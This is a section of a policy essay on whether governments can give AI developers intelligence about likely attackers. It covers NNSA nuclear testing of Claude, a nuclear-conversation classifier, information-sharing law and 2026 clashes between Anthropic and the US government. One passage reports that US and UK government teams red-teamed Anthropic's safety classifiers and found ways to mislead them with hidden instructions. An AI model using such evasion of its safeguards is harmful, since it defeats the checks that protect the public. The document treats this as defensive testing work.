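The objection doesn't justify requiring every small developer to investigate terrorists. A threat profile protects the public only if it changes the release or the safeguards, and a three-person team's guess about extremist groups would be a poor reason to change either. It would be more sensible to excuse the team from estimating the number of attackers but still require it to test what its model can do, using descriptions of attackers from someone better informed. If the team couldn't afford the test, it could ask a public institute or a larger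 partner to run it before the weights are published. This might delay the release by a few weeks, but after publication nobody could withdraw the model in response to the result.

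## Whether governments can deliver what companies lack

A developer that can't study extremist groups itself needs someone better informed to do it, and a government is the obvious candidate. American and British agencies have worked with AI companies long enough to have a track record. They have taught the companies a lot about the companies' own models and filters but, as far as the public record shows, very little about attackers.

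### A year of nuclear testing

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before. Firstpost noted that the company disclosed no findings because of the nature of the work.

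Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a list of indicators that the NNSA gave the company after a year of testing. The indicators separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier. To avoid revealing the NNSA's secrets or users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

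The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. Those three figures imply that about 27 per cent of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 or 4 per cent, which would mean a lot of false alarms in real traffic. Once Anthropic switched the classifier on, it flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

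The NNSA thus told Anthropic what a dangerous conversation looks like. Nothing public suggests that it also told the company who is trying to build a nuclear weapon, how many such people there are or what resources they have. The classifier works without this information, which would be necessary for a threat profile.

The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises the view of Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety. In her view the project is "security theater", because a classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a filter can't withhold what a model doesn't know, and without the test findings outsiders can't tell whether Claude knew anything that needed withholding. But a model might still help with the unclassified parts of a weapons project. A flagged conversation may also reveal someone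 worth investigating, even if the answers they got were useless.

Governments probably have the most to offer on nuclear weapons. States built them and have kept the most important knowledge to themselves, so no company could get it elsewhere. By contrast, much of the expertise on dangerous pathogens is in universities, and private firms such as Mandiant know a great deal about hackers. An official list of biological indicators would be useful, but it might not be much better than one from a good panel of virologists.

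### Government teams as stand-in attackers

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models by attacking them, both before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that they found a range of weaknesses, including ways to mislead the classifiers with hidden instructions, and that the company's engineers used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

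Anthropic learned from this exercise how its defences hold up against a skilled team, but not whether any such team is among its users. The exercise partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's worry that a company's own testers can't match a state's hackers, because government testers may come closer. But if officials held back their best techniques to keep them secret, Anthropic would still overestimate its filters.

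The British institute also builds tests that show how much a model could help an attacker. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee as head of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) urged designers to base such tests on realistic threat models. But even the most realistic test can't show who would want to misuse the model.

CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations. The US government has turned to its weapons laboratories for classified ones and, more recently, to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wants access to "all" models. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA is better placed than CAISI to know what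 foreign hackers can do, but too little has been published for outsiders to judge whether it shares any of that knowledge.

### Why each side holds back

Since security clearances are slow and go only to US citizens, a company may have to exclude the engineer who writes its biological filter from the briefing on what the filter should catch. The NNSA avoided this problem by writing a less secret document. That approach works well for warning signs that stay valid for years, but less well for a warning about a group active this month.

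Export-control law can prevent both companies and governments from sharing information. Hersman points out that the rules against spreading weapons knowledge bind both. If a company's testers find that a model gives an alarmingly good answer to a question about a chemical weapon, they would have to pass on the answer to report the problem properly, and the answer may itself be controlled information. Under US rules, showing such information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if that person works in the same office.

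Companies also worry about antitrust law. If several of them agreed that certain kinds of customers were too dangerous to serve, those customers could accuse them of a boycott. Hersman cites a 2014 statement by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department as a precedent for sharing information without raising antitrust concerns. She also suggests that a neutral body could combine companies' anonymised data, so that they never give it to one another directly.

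The Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities under a voluntary agreement. The legal uncertainty has not stopped them, though it may limit what they share. Meserole asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export control, and on when information a company volunteers to an agency might become public. He also wanted officials to strengthen existing channels instead of building new institutions, which he thought would be slower. Hersman disagrees with him on this. The industry funds Meserole's organisation and would keep more control over a channel it already runs.

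### A law on short extensions

For cyberattacks, Congress dealt with most of these problems in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act set up a system for the government to collect and distribute information on threats, and allowed companies to share such information with the government and one another, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. It also limits participating companies' liability, including under antitrust law. The information they share is exempt from public-records requests, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

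The Act lapsed in 2025, and Congress has since revived it only through short extensions. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current extension runs out on 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities and other industries have asked for one to 2035. Both parties broadly support a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social networks to restrict speech.

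Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies exchange intelligence. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought uncertainty about the Act might have discouraged newcomers. An AI developer setting up its first threat team would be a newcomer. Daniel also thought the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, though he wanted Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks.

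Permanent renewal would still leave a large gap. The Act protects the sharing of information about cyber threats, so a company that reported a suspicious virologist would presumably not be protected. This gap matters more than the repeated expiry dates, because companies have other sources of information on hackers but very few on people planning biological attacks.

### Staff and money in government

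CAISI had at most $20 million to spend in the 2025 financial year. At the salaries OpenAI has offered its national security investigators, that would pay for 47 to 87 people, with nothing left for computers, laboratories or managers. Government salaries are lower, so the money would pay for more people, but the best candidates could earn more at the companies they would be overseeing. The number of people CAISI employs does not seem to be public.

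Other agencies have been shrinking. Daniel told Roll Call that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, was issuing fewer alerts, and that NIST now gives context for only some of the software flaws it catalogues. He blamed both changes on cuts in federal staff and funding. An agency that struggles to describe the flaws it catalogues is unlikely to have staff to spare for describing unknown attackers.

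The government could borrow outside experts from the reserve that President Trump promised in his June 2026 memorandum. That might be the quickest way to get the skills. But many of the best candidates will work for AI developers or hope to, and some would be helping to decide how dangerous their employer's customers are. They would have the same conflict of interest that critics see in a developer's own assessment.

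### The events of June 2026

Relations between Anthropic and the government had already broken down once that year. The company had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that the talks collapsed in February and Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute had nothing to do with the nuclear evaluations, the government's most successful partnership with an AI developer, but it put them at risk. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that the Energy Department began to review all its Anthropic contracts, and there seems to be no public record of whether the evaluations survived.

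Relations between the two sides had improved by early June. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which declared a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector". The order set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). On 5 June he signed the national security memorandum, which gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies.

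A week later, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive demanding that it prevent foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling Is Targeted* described the grounds as vague concerns that "foreign nationals" might get hold of versions without working safeguards. That term covers about 95 per cent of the world's population, so it does little to identify a threat actor. Officials may have told the company more in private, but the public explanation did not describe an attacker's aims, skills or resources.

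In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official gave an account more sympathetic to the government, saying that nobody there had wanted this to happen but "our hands were tied". Other sources said that personality clashes and the government's struggle to keep up with the technology led it to use "a blunt instrument". If officials believed that a dangerous model was exposed, they had to act fast, and no law gave them a more precise tool. The two sides reached an agreement by 30 June, and the models were available again by the next day.

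The episode nevertheless gave every developer a reason to be careful about what it tells the government. A company that reports a flaw in its own safeguards can no longer assume that officials will help fix it rather than order the product off the market. Hersman's proposed firewall between threat information and punishment is meant to remove that fear, but it would depend on the same officials respecting it.

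The voluntary framework hasn't restored much confidence either. It allows the government up to 30 days of access to a leading model before release. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the government was in practice imposing one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Thirty days would be long enough for the NSA to tell a developer which foreign groups might want its model, but nobody outside the arrangement knows whether it does so.

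### What the 120-day tasks produced

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that the partnerships with developers are meant "to help secure America's most cutting-edge AI technologies". The aim is to stop foreigners from stealing models or copying them by distillation. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and better security for data centres. The memorandum doesn't mention helping companies estimate how many extremists might misuse their chatbots.

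Another clause directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. The Secretary of State must then plan how to share the findings with allies. The clause does not provide for sharing them with American developers.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No public account seems to exist of what the agencies had finished by then, although the government may have formed partnerships without announcing them. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and others. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

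Putting the intelligence director in charge is close to what Rosen and Covino had recommended. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as heading the group alongside Clayton. Ferguson's agency could give companies the antitrust guidance they have asked for, but it could also sue them, so they may hesitate to be frank in front of him. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the project does not include the government's civilian cyber defenders, who have long experience of exchanging warnings with industry.

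In the same week, the administration had moved towards leaving companies to manage misuse themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these steps would give a company new information about attackers.

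The clearest sign of a partnership came in December, when the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign spying (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). This fits the memorandum's instructions, though the NSA may have started the work for other reasons. The partnership should help companies defend their models against spies, which RAND thought they could not do alone at the highest level, but it would do little to help a developer estimate how many of its customers are dangerous. The agency would not say whether it had also asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as news reports had claimed. If it had, companies would be dealing with an agency that both offers help and asks for restraint, much as they were in June.

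### How much governments know

Proposals for government help have so far assumed that officials have useful knowledge and only need a way to pass it on. That is probably right about foreign intelligence services and long-established terrorist groups, but less likely to be right about people who become dangerous because a model supplied the skill they lacked. Agencies find suspects by following known groups, recruiting informants and watching borders and purchases. A graduate student with a grievance, no accomplices and no criminal record may not appear in any of their files, and the first sign of trouble could be a conversation with a chatbot.

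Hersman accepts that the government has gaps too, writing that the private sector's dominance of frontier AI leaves a "critical gap" in understanding how threats are changing. Anthropic's biological cases fit this, since the company found the activity in its own records. In an example from hiring, Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. A government could describe how such operatives usually behave, but it would need the employer's records to count the attempts.

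If companies and governments each see part of the problem, they could learn something from comparing their lists that neither could learn alone. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency has a list of 60 people interested in biological weapons, a developer has a list of 40, and 12 people are on both. The developer has found 12 of the agency's 60, or a fifth. If it finds a fifth of all such people, and its list contains 40, there are about 200 in total:

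$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

Together, the two lists contain 88 different people, so about 112 would be on neither. NIST asks developers for this kind of figure, but no developer can get it from its own accounts.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent. If careful people avoid both the police and commercial chatbots, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If people who know that the police are watching them also avoid chatbots, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Chance also matters when there are only a few matches. Finding 6 instead of 12 would double the estimate to 400. A rough estimate might still be enough for release decisions that need only a broad band of likelihood.

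### The objection from civil liberties

Comparing lists requires names, and many people don't want companies to give their users' names to the state. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Police normally have to persuade a judge before they can read someone's private messages. If companies volunteered the messages, officials could read them without a judge deciding whether the suspicion was reasonable.

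*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy in the June memorandum. The memorandum forbids the use of AI for unauthorised surveillance, but people disagree about what the law ought to authorise. Distrust also comes from the right, where Senator Paul's amendment is a response to officials' contacts with social networks under President Biden. Anthropic would be in an awkward position too, because it gave up Pentagon business over the surveillance of Americans.

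The strength of the objection depends partly on when a company reports someone. In the earlier invented example, reporting everyone the filter flagged would put about 10,000 innocent scientists into a government database, while waiting for two further checks would put in only one. Most people would find the second outcome much easier to accept, but real investigators rarely have evidence that good, as Anthropic's biological cases showed.

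Government databases also leak. Nextgov reported in November 2026 that someone had hacked an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If users came to believe that AI companies were reporting them, those with something to hide would be the first to move to open-weight models, where neither the companies nor the state could monitor them.

The nuclear classifier suggests a way to avoid much of this. The government described the warning signs, and the company searched its own traffic for them without having to share users' conversations. This protects privacy well and should suit a developer that wants a better filter. But officials don't learn who triggered the filter, so they can't use it to count attackers. If a case looks like a real plot, the company could give the police a name under existing rules for emergencies, and a judge could decide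 on anything further.

Hersman proposes the National Counterterrorism Center as a model, because it has oversight and written rules to protect information about "U.S. persons", a category that includes American citizens. Such rules are much less reassuring to users elsewhere. A chemist in Brazil who uses an American model, for example, would have good reason to ask what protects her conversations from American intelligence.

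### Developers outside the United States and Britain

Nearly all the government help described so far has gone to American companies. Hersman sees "profound knowledge gaps" between the United States and Britain on one side and most other countries on the other. The gaps predate AI, and she expects them to widen because foreign governments have so little access to frontier models. She would start with existing links, such as the one between CAISI and the British institute, and perhaps add Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The alliance does not include France, where the AI developer Mistral is based.

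A company that has to consider malicious actors under the EU's Code of Practice can't expect much help from the EU's AI Office. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the Office has no intelligence service to consult. A French developer could turn to capable French agencies, but a start-up in a small member state would have to rely on a much smaller service, which might get its best information from the US government on condition that it doesn't pass it on.

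Chinese developers are the hardest case. The June memorandum treats foreign AI largely as a threat to collect intelligence on, so American agencies are very unlikely to brief DeepSeek or Alibaba about terrorists, even though terrorists anywhere can download those companies' models. Americans might be safer if DeepSeek knew which abilities to leave out of its next release, but a briefing detailed enough to be useful could also reveal to the Chinese government what American agencies know and how they found out.

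Industry channels don't reach these developers either. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it in partnership with the NNSA, but all six members of the forum are American. Developers in most of the world can count on no official help beyond what governments publish.
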